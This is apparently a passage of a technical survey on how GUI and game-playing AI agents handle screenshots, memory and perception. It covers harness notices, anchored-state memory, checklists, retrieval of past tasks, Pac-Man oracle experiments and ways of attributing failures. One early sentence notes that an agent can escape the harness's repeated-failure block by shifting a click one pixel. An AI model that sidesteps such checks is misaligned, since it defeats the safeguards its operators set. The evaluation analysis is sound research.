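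2. **The history follows.** The placeholder for each screenshot older than the last three warns that the screen may have changed since. Shell output and file contents stay in full, and the harness never summarizes the history.
3. **Temporary notices come last.** They give the remaining budget and repeat the briefing, because models attend less to the middle of a long input. The harness deletes them after the call, so they don't pile up.

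The notices can also include reminders. If the agent makes six edits in a window without using the save shortcut, the harness reminds it to save. After eight looks in a row, the harness reminds it to act. When the same call has failed in the same way three times, the harness suggests another approach, and after six failures it blocks the call. These counters are crude because the harness doesn't detect a save made through a menu, and an agent can avoid the block by moving a failing click by one pixel.

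Replacing old screenshots with placeholders reduces the discount for recently processed input. The discount applies only up to the first point where the input differs from the previous call, so when the harness replaces a screenshot, everything after that point counts as new. An agent that keeps every screenshot sends far more tokens but can get the discount on nearly all of them.

The openJiuwen Team tested this design on 93 tasks that involve several applications, and the full agent scored 89.5%. Without the notices and repeated-failure checks, it scored 82.9% with only the latest screenshot and 84.0% with every screenshot. The team argues that a single screenshot leaves out the window the agent is copying from, while a full set makes the current screen hard to find among outdated ones. That may be true, but losing the notices could explain the whole drop, because the team didn't run the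 agent with three screenshots and no notices.

The two reduced versions differ only in the number of screenshots, so the experiment does isolate that effect. Going from one screenshot to as many as 112 raised the total score by the equivalent of one task, which is within the variation between runs. Opus 5 evidently managed most of these tasks with its text history alone. However, it reached the action limit in seven runs with one screenshot, compared with three when it kept them all.

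The harness has two other mechanisms, one that runs before the first action and one that runs after each action. The first is a read-only pass that checks that the files and features the user mentions exist, then writes the briefing. When the briefing quotes a rule from the application notes, the harness replaces the quote with the full paragraph, so that conditions such as "only in the image editor" aren't lost. The notes carry over between tasks and so serve as cross-task memory. When the team removed the pass, the preloaded notes and the machine snapshot, the agent failed 3 more of the 50 tasks. Two of the three failed because the agent didn't know a convention in the notes, such as that "the current directory" means the one open in the terminal. The team wrote most of the harness's general rules after seeing the agent fail, so part of the benefit may come from adaptation to this benchmark.

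After each click or keystroke, the harness reports whether it delivered the input and returns a new image of the window. With these checks removed, the agent completed 2 fewer of the 49 tasks, but neither failure came from a missing check. On the GIMP tasks, the agent compensated by requesting screen images 195 times instead of 61, which raised the estimated cost by 57%.

### Running summaries

With a running summary, the model replaces old screens with a short account of its progress, which it rewrites as it works. This saves a lot of computation. HiconAgent, a three-billion-parameter agent cited in the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), needed 25.2 trillion operations with a compressed history and 35.8 trillion without. Mano scored 2.8 points higher with a summarized history and the same training data, but that version also kept fewer images and added a step in which the model reflects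 on its past actions.

Each time an agent rewrites its summary, it risks losing details. Suppose each rewrite preserves a given detail with probability 0.995. In OSWorld 2.0's reimbursement task, the agent read an account code at step 9 and first needed it at step 290. If it had rewritten its summary at every step, the code would have survived all 281 rewrites only 24% of the time. Rewriting every 20 steps would raise that to 93%. The agent could also copy the code into a separate note that it never rewrites, but at step 9 it may not know that the code will matter. PAL-UI, another system in the survey, lets the agent retrieve an earlier screenshot when it needs a missing detail, but this works only if the agent notices that its summary lacks it.

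### AndroTMem and anchored states

*AndroTMem* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on details they need again many steps later. The test has 1,069 tasks in 50 Android apps, with an average of 32 steps and a maximum of 65. The tasks come from more than 70 templates in which later steps depend on earlier results. In one task, the agent compares the price of AirPods Pro 2 on two shopping apps, JD and Taobao, adds the cheaper one to the cart and shares it. The instruction doesn't include the prices, and neither app shows the other's price. Human annotators carried out every task and recorded the screenshots, the actions and state anchors, short records of results that later steps depend on.

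This test uses recorded screenshots instead of a live phone. At each step, the model receives the recorded screenshot and proposes an action, which the benchmark compares with the recorded action. A tap counts as correct if it lands on the target element or within 14% of the screen from the recorded point. The task completion rate is the share of tasks in which the model reaches the final anchor and satisfies the dependencies among the earlier ones. This measure is much more lenient than completion on a live device. Gemini 3 Flash matched only 46.1% of the recorded actions but completed 55.2% of the tasks by this measure.

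Every model did worse on longer tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute most of this decline to memory failures within the task rather than to isolated errors of perception or action. The recorded screens give this conclusion some support, because a wrong action can't take the model to a wrong page and lead to further errors there. But longer tasks may also have harder screens, and the paper doesn't count failures by cause. It relies on the drop in performance with task length and on examples, such as a model that forgets a price or a contact. Two of its five "history-related" failure types are also doubtful as memory failures, since moving on without confirming that a subgoal succeeded is a failure of checking, and getting stuck on a pop-up is a failure of recovery.

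Better evidence comes from changing the format of the history and leaving everything else alone. Shi and colleagues propose Anchored State Memory, which stores the history as a list of anchors:

mₖ = ⟨typeₖ, contentₖ, evidenceₖ, linksₖ⟩

The type is one of six: a completed subgoal, a change of state, a step that a later one depends on, an exception such as an error dialog, background information, or the end of the task. The content is the fact itself, the evidence points to the screen or step it came from, and the links connect it to other anchors. At each step t, the agent does three things with the current screen sₜ and its stored anchors A:

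Âₜ = Retrieve(sₜ, Aₜ₋₁)

aₜ = Act(sₜ, Âₜ)

Aₜ = Update(Aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

The agent retrieves the currently relevant anchors, chooses an action and updates the list. In the shopping task, it stores the JD price of 1,249 and later the Taobao price of 1,329. It then adds an anchor recording that JD is cheaper, linked to both prices. The screen now shows the Taobao product page with an add-to-cart button. The model pressed that button when it had the raw history or a summary, but opened JD when it had the anchors.

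Each model wrote its own summaries and anchors under fixed rules, and the human anchors served only for scoring. The table gives task completion rates for six of the ten models tested with all three formats:

| Model | Raw history | Summary | Anchors | Tokens per step (raw / summary / anchors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.5% | 17.1% | 23.3% | 2,676 / 911 / 1,512 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.6% | 33.2% | 2,894 / 1,349 / 1,784 |
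| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 40.8% | 63.4% | 2,714 / 1,364 / 1,810 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.2% | 56.4% | 65.1% | 6,239 / 2,021 / 2,504 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.0% | 42.4% | 46.2% | 13,013 / 5,691 / 6,066 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.6% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 4,763 / 1,344 / 1,927 |

Anchors beat the raw history by 6 to 30 points and used fewer tokens in all ten models. Their lead over summaries was usually smaller, with a median of about five points, though the two Gemini 2.5 models gained 17 and 23. For Qwen, summaries accounted for 26 of the 30 points, and anchors added the other four. The raw history was probably incomplete. Halfway through a typical task there are about 16 past screenshots, and Qwen's 13,000 tokens per step would cover only about five at 1080p.

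These gains show that memory matters on tasks built to require it, but not that it is the main source of error. With anchors, Gemini 3 Flash's action accuracy rose from 46.1% to 59.0%, which removed about a quarter of its mismatches. GPT-5's rose from 12.4% to 21.6%, which removed about a tenth. Some of the remaining mismatches are presumably valid alternative routes, and better memory might remove others. But GPT-5 still misses about four actions in five on correct screens, so it must have other serious problems.

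### Checklists

An anchor can record that a price exists, but an agent working through a list also needs to know which items it has finished. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, give their agent a structured checklist called ATMem. It records the current phase (collecting information or acting on it), the files still to read, the constraints from the instruction, and an entry for each item. Each numbered entry holds the item's contents and status (remaining, finished or skipped). The harness puts the checklist into the prompt at every step, and the model returns an updated copy with its next action.

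In one example, the task was to delete three particular expenses from a list full of similar ones. An agent with plain notes wrote down the three names but didn't record which ones it had deleted. It kept searching parts of the list it had already covered until it reached the 100-step limit. With the checklist, the same framework finished in 31 steps.

A checklist makes one kind of error harder to notice, though. If the agent marks an expense as deleted when the deletion failed, it has no reason to check that expense again, whereas an agent with plain notes might have noticed the failure by chance. With ten items and a 1% chance of a false "finished" on each, about one task in ten ends with something undone. This can happen because the model writes its action and its checklist update in the same reply, before the next screenshot shows whether the action worked. AndroTMem's anchors have the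 same problem. The agent can in principle invalidate an anchor, but the published reply format has no field for doing so. A misreading that enters either kind of memory can therefore persist, as it can in the Pac-Man agent's maintained state.

### Training the model to manage its own memory

Even a good checklist costs tokens, and many tasks don't need one. Liu, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on successful runs by a stronger agent, to teach it the format. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it when the checklist is worth having. For each training task, half of the attempts have memory switched on and half have it switched off. Attempt i earns the reward

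Rᵢ = Vᵢ − α zᵢ ρᵢ

Here Vᵢ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, zᵢ is 1 if memory is on and 0 if it is off, ρᵢ is the fraction of steps at which the model wrote to memory, and α sets the size of the penalty for writing. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for its group. If the model succeeds on a task equally often with and without memory, the attempts with memory receive slightly lower rewards, and the model learns to leave the checklist empty on such tasks.

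| Training | Success on AndroidWorld | Success on MobileWorld | AndroidWorld tasks where the agent used memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 9.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 70.7% | 17.2% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 20.7% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then the on/off method | 76.6% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

The 23-point jump from fine-tuning can't be attributed to memory alone, because the model also learned from successful examples of phone use, and the table has no version fine-tuned on the same examples without the checklist. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, in which the on/off method added 1.8 and 2.6 points, or about two tasks on AndroidWorld, and cut memory use by almost a third. During training, attempts with memory on kept earning higher rewards than those with it off, which is more direct evidence that the checklist helps. On the paper's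 own harder test, where the agent must act on some entries in a list and leave similar ones alone, even the trained model finished only 3% to 6% of tasks.

Other systems give the model more control over its memory. In *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), the model condenses its action history as it works, and storing a fact from the screen is one of the actions it can choose, like tapping. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Memory-R1, which can add, update or delete an entry, or leave the memory unchanged, and earns a reward only when the change helps solve the task. Deletion matters because an agent that can only add entries can't remove outdated ones, such as a budget limit that a manager has since changed.

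*Mem-W* (2026) stores memory as vectors rather than readable notes. It compresses both the current session and records of earlier tasks into these vectors, which the model reads alongside the screenshot, so one mechanism serves as working memory and cross-task memory. The paper reports gains of up to 30 points. But a person can't inspect the vectors directly, which would make it hard to tell whether a wrong figure came from a misreading or from the compression.

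### Retrieving past experience

Cross-task memory is meant to help with a different problem, not knowing how to do a task. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, from June 2026, tests the effect of giving an agent screenshots from similar tasks. The agent used GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. Its working memory always held up to three recent screenshots with their actions. The cross-task memory came from AgentNet, a public collection of recorded computer tasks.

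A language-model judge then read the record of each failed or partly failed task and assigned any of four labels that applied:

- **Cognitive failure:** the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or what counts as success. This includes assuming that a failed action worked and stopping too early.
- **Visual state misunderstanding:** it misreads the visible screen, for instance by believing that a closed dialog is open.
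- **Hidden operation blindness:** it fails to find a command that isn't on the screen, such as one in a submenu or behind a shortcut.
- **Grounding error:** it intends the right target but misses it.

The percentages below are shares of all tasks, including successful ones, and one task can have several labels.

| Cross-task memory | Success | Cognitive failure | Misread screen | Hidden operation | Grounding error |
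|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem (crops, narrower search, recovery examples) | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots reduced cognitive failures and misreadings but increased the other two kinds of error. The paper attributes the increase to distraction. An old screenshot helps the agent recognize its situation, but nearly all of the image is irrelevant to the next action. In one task, the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. Without memory, it guessed the wrong menu. With a full screenshot, it aimed for the right icon in the sidebar but clicked in the wrong place. With a crop of that part of the sidebar, it clicked the icon.

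To make a crop, the system compares the screenshots before and after a recorded action and draws the smallest box around the pixels that changed. It then expands the box to the smallest panel, dialog or window that contains it. If nothing changed, it keeps the whole screenshot. At each step, the simplest version searches the entire collection for similar crops.

AGMem, the full method, narrows that search. It splits the user's instruction into subtasks and selects recorded tasks that have similar subtasks. From those tasks, it gives the agent the five steps that best match the current subtask and the screen region that last changed. A second model call checks each proposed action before it runs. If it finds a mistake, the harness blocks the action and retrieves examples of people or agents recovering from a similar mistake.

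Success rose from 20.4% with full screenshots to 27.2% with AGMem, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or 33.3% in relative terms. Cropping alone provided 5.4 of the 6.8 points. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, the agent finished 1 task in 50 with or without memory.

In the last two rows of the table, AGMem cut misreadings by 36 points compared with cropping alone, or about 114 tasks, but only four or five more tasks succeeded. Most of those 114 tasks evidently had another problem that was enough to make them fail. With no memory, nearly every failed task had the cognitive label, and most also had the misreading label, so the counts can't show which error caused the failure. Some of AGMem's improvement may also come from the check it adds before every action.

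The judge's instructions define a fifth label, memory over-following, that the results table leaves out. It covers cases where the agent imitates the retrieved example instead of doing its own task. For instance, an agent in LibreOffice may keep trying to open Visual Studio Code because the example came from that program. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) addresses a related problem on phones, where a past task can resemble the user's request without fitting the current screen. Its method matches past actions to that screen before suggesting one.

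Cross-task memory is more clearly useful when the missing information exists only in the user's past. *MemU-Bench* (2026) gives agents vague requests that make sense only given the user's earlier actions, which are scattered through long, interleaved records of phone use. All the models it tests fail without this history. Plain summaries of the history help general models far more than models specialized for operating screens, possibly because the specialized models have had less training in using long text. AppMem, the paper's own method, organizes the records by app and improves a combined score for success and efficiency by up to 51.2%.

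## Games as tests with a known true state

Someone has to go back through a desktop agent's screenshots and notes to find out whether it misread a price or forgot it. Games make this much easier because the program stores the true state, such as the position of every wall, pellet and ghost in Pac-Man. An experimenter can compare the agent's reading of the screen, or its memory, with that state at every step. The experimenter can also give the agent the true state in place of its own reading, which is called an oracle substitution.

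### Scoring a component or replacing it

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) scores the perception, memory, planning and decisions of navigation agents separately against correct answers. Such scores locate errors, while oracle substitution measures what they cost:

Δ = S(z*) − S(z)

Here S(z) is the agent's success rate with its own readings, S(z*) is its rate with the true ones, and Δ is the gain from perfect reading.

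*PRISM* (2026) runs this experiment with GPT-5.2 on 45 tasks in a simulated home, where a perception module lists the objects in view. The agent succeeded 74% of the time with the true list and 62% with a list from a vision-language model. Perfect perception would therefore remove 12 of the 38 percentage points of failure, or about a third. Randomly leaving 40% of the objects off the true list lowered success only to 64%, so the vision-language model's errors did slightly more harm than these random omissions. *PRISM* attributes this to the model's errors being systematic. An object omitted at random may reappear at the next look, but one that the model never recognizes stays missing.

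Substituting the true state can also measure more than reading, because the state often arrives as text, which may be easier for the model to use than an image, and it can include facts that no single image shows. But Δ will be small if the agent can't use the true state it is given. In *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (2026), an untrained model solved only 35.2% of small spatial puzzles given as exact text. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) likewise finds language models unreliable at simple two-player games in text form.

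### Pac-Man without a screen

The Pac-Man study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026) moves one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from text mazes to screenshots. In the text version, the model received the maze as characters, with a summary of the current state and its recent moves, and answered with one of four directions. To clear a maze, it had to eat every ordinary pellet within 512 actions, with three spare lives.

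Before training, the model cleared 2 of 96 games on the easiest mazes, which were 7×7 grids with one ghost and nine pellets. It cleared none of 96 on 15×15 mazes with four ghosts and 118 pellets. The model received the game as text, not images, so these failures came from handling the text or choosing moves.

Wang and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on seven stages of increasing difficulty. In the last stage, many training games started from states saved shortly before an earlier death. The model then cleared 78 of 96 games (81.25%) on eight held-out 15×15 mazes. That figure slightly overstates its performance, because they used the same eight mazes to pick the best version of the model. The skill didn't extend to the next stage, which had larger mazes and 192 pellets. Two versions that had cleared 77 and 61 of 96 games at the previous stage cleared none there.

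Success during training was an even worse guide. In one batch the model won all 192 games, but 132 of them were last-stage games that started from saved states, and 48 of those started with a single pellet left.

### Reading the maze from a screenshot

For the visual version, the model first had to learn to transcribe a 25×21 maze. Wang and colleagues trained the vision encoder with the language part fixed, then the language part with the encoder fixed, so that the model couldn't make up for poor vision by memorizing layouts. On 531 screenshots, it transcribed the whole maze correctly 48.2% of the time after visual training on one maze size, 75.5% after training on several sizes, and 80.4% after the language training. It transcribed 51 of 64 mazes correctly from a family it hadn't seen, which is about the same rate.

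Whole-maze accuracy is a strict measure because one wrong cell among 525 makes the whole transcription count as wrong. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 80.4% would correspond to about one wrong cell in 2,400. In a separate test with 72 transcriptions, the model got 37,797 of 37,800 cells right, and the three errors made three mazes count as wrong.

### The same model in a better harness

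Playing the game takes more than reading the maze, so the next experiment had the model choose routes. The harness used true positions from the game to propose up to ten routes, such as one toward some pellets or one away from a ghost. The model looked at the screenshot and chose a route, and the harness carried it out.

Wang and colleagues varied two parts of this harness. One change improves the safety check by looking two moves ahead and testing whether Pac-Man can escape after reaching a nearby target. The other makes the harness follow the chosen route until the route is finished or becomes unsafe, instead of recalculating it after every move. The table shows how many of 64 games, all on the same map, the agent cleared in each setting.

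| Model | Safety check | Route | No spare lives | Three spare lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Basic | Recalculated | 2 | 17 |
| Original | Improved | Recalculated | 11 | 37 |
| Original | Basic | Kept | 3 | 27 |
| Original | Improved | Kept | 9 | 37 |
| Trained to read mazes | Basic | Recalculated | 7 | 40 |
| Trained to read mazes | Improved | Recalculated | 18 | 59 |
| Trained to read mazes | Basic | Kept | 9 | 39 |
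| Trained to read mazes | Improved | Kept | 27 | 62 |

With three spare lives, the trained model went from 40 wins to 62 without any change to its weights. The safety check accounted for 19 of the 22 extra wins. Keeping to the route made no real difference with the basic check and added three wins with the better one.

Training the model to read mazes helped about as much, raising clears from 17 to 40 in the original harness and from 37 to 62 in the improved one. The model was trained to transcribe screenshots and answer questions about them, not to play, so the extra clears probably came from better reading, even though the harness was already computing routes from true positions.

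The performance of current commercial models also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Luna received structured information about the game state along with either an image or a text maze. It cleared none of 50 games with either input when it chose every move itself, but cleared 10 of 50 with images and 14 of 50 with text when it chose among routes.

### How one wrong cell stays in memory

In the next version, the harness had to build its map from screenshots and limited feedback. An early prototype cleared none of its 128 games. Wang and colleagues trace one of its errors in detail, with positions given as [row, column]:

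1. The model correctly places Pac-Man at [17, 16] but lists five ghosts. The game has four, and the harness rejects the whole answer.
2. The harness falls back on a full reading of the map. This reading puts Pac-Man one cell too far right, at [17, 17], which the stored map correctly marks as a wall.
3. Pac-Man can only stand on floor, so the update rule changes the wall at [17, 17] to floor.
4. The next reading has Pac-Man in the right place, but it doesn't restore the wall. The harness can now plan a route through it.

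The memory error persisted after the perception error, which lasted one step. This case shows how an error can spread, but we can't infer from it how many losses such errors caused, because the prototype also differed from the earlier system in other ways.

The revised harness stores walls, pellets and moving characters separately, so a misplaced character can no longer change the recorded walls. In two test runs of 64 and 57 steps, Pac-Man's recorded position and the remaining pellets stayed correct throughout. But a wall misread at the start now stays wrong for the whole game.

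A later system used this design and received more feedback from the game, such as how far Pac-Man had moved. It cleared 19 of 64 games with no spare lives and 55 of 64 with three. A harness that had true positions cleared seven more games with no spare lives and five more with three, but it still failed 38 of the 64 games with no spare lives. This comparison is the closest the study comes to an oracle substitution over full games, although the two systems also used different amounts of computation.

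### The missing direction of the ghosts

The later system knew where Pac-Man was but often didn't know which way the ghosts were moving. A single screenshot doesn't show this, because the ghosts' eyes in this version of the game point toward Pac-Man. Wang and colleagues took 431 states from four games, all of which the agent lost, and ran the safety check on each state with different inputs:

| Input to the safety check | States in which it rejected every tested action |
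|---|---|
| The agent's own estimates | 292 |
| True ghost headings | 92 |
| True ghost positions within each cell | 292 |
| Both | 93 |

The headings mattered, but not the finer positions. However, part of the effect's size comes from the design of the check, which rejects an action whenever it lacks the heading of an active ghost. At least one heading was unknown in 291 of the 431 states, so the harness rejected many actions because it lacked information, not because it had found danger.

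Much of that information is easy to recover by comparing a ghost's position in two successive readings, which gave the right direction in 23 of the 27 cases where it gave one. When the model was given both images instead, it answered "up" in all 21 cases and was right twice. Even a correct direction describes only the ghost's last move, and the ghost can turn at the next corner.

No experiment here shows that supplying headings helps the model win more games. The 431 states are highly correlated because they come from four games on one map, and the test changed the inputs to a check without continuing the games from those states. In a small trial with full games, the model cleared four out of four games with three spare lives and none out of four without spare lives. Adding motion information to its prompt lowered the first result to three out of four and left the second unchanged. Wang and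 colleagues also examined 24 moments just before a death. In 16 of them, every available move led to immediate death, so the decisive mistake must have come earlier.

### Text, images and memory in other games

Older game tests show that adding an image can help one model and hurt another. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gave models a text description of the current state in six games, then added an image of the same state in the games that have graphics. GPT-4o's average progress fell from 32.3% to 22.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.6% to 35.5%. GPT-4o still had the text, so missing information can't explain its decline, and the image itself apparently made it perform worse.

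These averages are only roughly comparable, because the game without graphics apparently counts only toward the text score. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero on that game, and leaving out that zero would explain nearly all of its rise from 21.0% to 25.8%.

The hard games were still hard with text input. The best model got 1.5% of the way through NetHack, a long dungeon game. Models often died from eating rotten food, although they could explain the danger when Paglieri and colleagues asked separately. Models have since improved a great deal. According to a post by Karten (2026), Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed by June 2026, apparently from images alone.

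*lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes closer to a true substitution. In grid games, its perception module replaces the image with a list of objects taken directly from the game program. Its memory module supplies recent states and actions, along with written lessons from past mistakes. The table shows scores on Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles.

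| Model | Sokoban (neither / memory / true state / both) | 2048 (neither / memory / true state / both) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 / 1.3 / 5.3 / 5.3 | 97.6 / 115.1 / 117.0 / 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 / 1.0 / 6.0 / 4.3 | 120.5 / 118.0 / 117.4 / 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 / 0.3 / 0.7 / 2.3 | 114.2 / 107.1 / 115.3 / 113.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 44.6 / 98.1 / 73.7 / 106.0 |
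| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 57.8 / 102.5 / 66.3 / 108.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 70.4 / 107.0 / 73.3 / 106.7 |

On Sokoban, perception was the bottleneck for the two strongest models, whose scores rose at least fourfold when they were given the true state. The three weakest scored zero even when given the position of every box, so planning was also a problem for them.

*lmgame-Bench* calls memory essential for 2048, which is a stronger claim than its scores support. Memory raised the three weakest models from well below the random-play average of 100.4 to about that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored highest without help, gained nothing from it. The memory also included lessons written by another model, o3, so some of the benefit may have come from o3's advice rather than from remembering the game.

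Games with other players depend even more on strategy. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on ten such games and scored reading and play separately. The best model, o3, recognized 84.9% of the elements on screen. It correctly predicted other players' next moves 46.6% of the time, compared with 23.0% for random guessing. It scored 31.4 overall on a scale where random play scores 0 and near-perfect play scores 100, while people averaged 62.7.

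An agent that misreads 15% of the elements could easily lose because of it, so the 84.9% alone doesn't rule out perception as the cause. But when Xu and colleagues replaced the images with text in three of the games, the reasoning models did only slightly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are further evidence that poor play also had other causes. It read the screen about equally well with and without extended reasoning (81.1% and 80.5%), but its result was 18.1 with reasoning and −0.6 without. These models are from 2025, and the share of errors due to perception may be different in the newest ones.

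### Programs that do the reading

*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a program in advance, which then plays the game without the model. In the perception stage, the model writes code that extracts positions and other facts from each frame. It next writes helper functions, such as one that finds the nearest obstacle, and finally a strategy that uses them. The experimenters can replace the perception code and the helper functions with correct versions.

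They tested 13 models on 16 browser games, including Tetris and Flappy Bird. Scores run from 0 for the weakest model's result on a game to 1 for the strongest's, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean good play. The table gives averages for two models:

| What the strategy had to work with | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading code and helper functions | 0.255 | 0.600 |
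| Correct reading code, no helper functions | 0.036 | 0.120 |
| The model's own reading code and helper functions | 0.013 | 0.052 |

The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of accurate readings from that of useful calculations, because the correct helper functions provided both. Tong and colleagues say that reading errors lead to the collapse from the first row to the last, which would suggest a perception bottleneck. But most of the drop also occurs in the middle row, where the program still has the true state and lacks only the helper functions.

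Tong and colleagues also conclude that the bottleneck is turning partial information into good decisions, partly because models that read well didn't reliably have better strategies (a rank correlation of 0.34, which could be due to chance). This argument is weak because they gave models the true state when measuring strategy, so reading errors could not have lowered the strategy scores.

Writing code to read a screen is also different from reading the screen directly. The models often guessed color ranges that matched nothing in the game. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.052 with its own code, but 0.357 when it looked at screenshots during play and named each action. It could evidently read these games well enough to play some of them, but it couldn't write code in advance that read them reliably.

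### What carries over to office software

The wall that turned into floor has close equivalents on a desktop. For example, an agent may have recorded a file as saved when it is not. Storing facts separately, according to the kind of evidence that can change them, should help there too.

Error rates in games are less likely to carry over to ordinary screen tasks. Many game images look unlike a model's training images, and objects move between observations, so games probably exaggerate how often an agent misreads ordinary forms and menus. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet coped well with game images partly because it had trained on computer use. Games such as Sokoban also require long plans, whereas copying a total into an expense form requires almost no planning. A model that fails at Sokoban even when given the true state might still complete the form if given a perfect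 transcript of the screen.

Memory is probably harder on a desktop than in Pac-Man. A Pac-Man maze has 525 cells and a few moving characters, nearly all of them visible at once. An office agent may need to recall an account code it saw 280 steps earlier, on a page with dozens of other numbers.

Training on games transfers to other tasks to some extent. In *lmgame-Bench*, training a 7-billion-parameter text model on a small version of Sokoban raised its score on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, from 7.0 to 19.1. The same training lowered its score on database questions from 25.0 to 17.5. Since the model received no images, any skill that transferred was in making decisions, not reading screens.

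Oracle substitution is harder on a desktop than in a game, because no single program stores the full state of a task. Some of that state is available, such as saved files and the databases behind the imitation websites in OSWorld 2.0. An experimenter could use these to give an agent the true contents of every page. Supplying a perfect memory would take more work, because someone would first have to decide which of those contents the agent will need later.

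## How much failure is due to perception and memory

Because full oracle substitution is hard on a desktop, most estimates of what causes failure come from people or models labeling failed trajectories. Some label every error they find. Others look for a single cause, usually the earliest error that made the run fail. Others record which subgoal the agent failed to reach, without naming a cause.

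Suppose the receipt agent mistakes the subtotal for the total and submits it without checking. An annotator who labels every error would record a misreading and a skipped check, while one who labels only the earliest error would record just the misreading. An annotator who labels failed subgoals would record that the agent never entered the right total, but that label doesn't show whether the agent misread the number, forgot it or mistyped it.

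*CUADebug* (2026), a project on diagnosing and repairing failed runs, has annotators find the earliest decisive error. They work backward from the last step, asking whether each step contains a new mistake or only inherits an older one. In one OSWorld task, an agent had to make a line chart of monthly sales. At step 21 it decided that "Points and Lines" was already selected, but the screen showed "Points Only", and the finished chart had no lines. Two annotators chose step 21 as the decisive error and called it a misreading. The agent could also have caught the mistake by looking at the finished chart, but the procedure does not count missed chances to catch an error.

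### How the rule changes the answer

Suppose that perception errors ruin 40% of runs, memory errors 30% and decision errors 50%, all independently. The agent succeeds only when it avoids all three:

(1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.21

The other 79% of runs fail, many for more than one reason. An agent reads a fact, remembers it, then acts on it, and the table's single-cause rules are based on the assumption that errors occur in that order.

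| | Perception | Memory | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that this error ruins | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of failures, labeling every error | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Share of failures, labeling the earliest error | 51% | 23% | 27% |
| Share of failures, labeling the latest error | 18% | 19% | 63% |
| Success rate after fixing only this error | 35% | 30% | 42% |

Perception is the most common cause of failure when each failed run is attributed to its earliest error, but the least common when the same runs are attributed to their latest error. Eliminating decision errors would raise the success rate most, by 21 points, compared with 14 for perception errors and 9 for memory errors. Each gain equals the share of runs in which that kind of error is the only one. Together, the gains account for 44 of the 79 points lost to failure. The other 35 points are runs with at least two kinds of error,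 which would still fail if only one kind were fixed.

Labeling every error ranks the components correctly here, but only because the errors are independent. If misreadings lead to bad decisions, an annotator will label both, and perfect perception would remove both. Improving perception would then help more than its share of the labels suggests.

### One mistake, several names

Even annotators who follow the same rule can put the same mistake in different categories. *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that grade agents' runs, allows several labels per failure, including separate ones for perception and memory. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assigns one cause per run and groups the causes into planning, execution and grounding, and verification. *CUADebug* also assigns one cause, but its main groups are perception, grounding, reasoning and system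 faults.

| What the agent does | *OSReward* | Dong and colleagues | *CUADebug* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a label | Perception | No category | Perception |
| Clicks the wrong spot | Action | Execution and grounding | Grounding |
| Loses a fact it found earlier | Memory | Execution and grounding | Reasoning |
| Overlooks an error message | Perception | Verification | Perception or reasoning |
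| Stops before the task is done | Planning | Verification | Reasoning |
| Repeats an action that does nothing | Planning | Verification or planning | Reasoning |

So when an agent forgets an account code, one study counts the failure under memory, another under grounding and the third under reasoning. Models don't converge on the same categories either. *CUADebug* had Gemini 2.5 Pro build its own list of categories from failed runs four times, with the runs in a different random order each time, and no category name appeared in more than one list.

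### An audit of 150 failed runs

An annotator has to confirm that an agent failed before asking why. Dong and colleagues took 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures: 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from a 2025 collection of web agents' runs. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, read every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed, and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' labels.

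Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs, the agent had completed the task and the scoring script rejected its answer. In the other seven, the task was impossible or something blocked it. One task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. Five more runs were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures. (The audit covers only recorded failures, so it can't show how often benchmarks pass runs that should have failed.)

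Dong and colleagues then looked for the earliest decisive error in each genuine failure:

| Group | Error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Violates the instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
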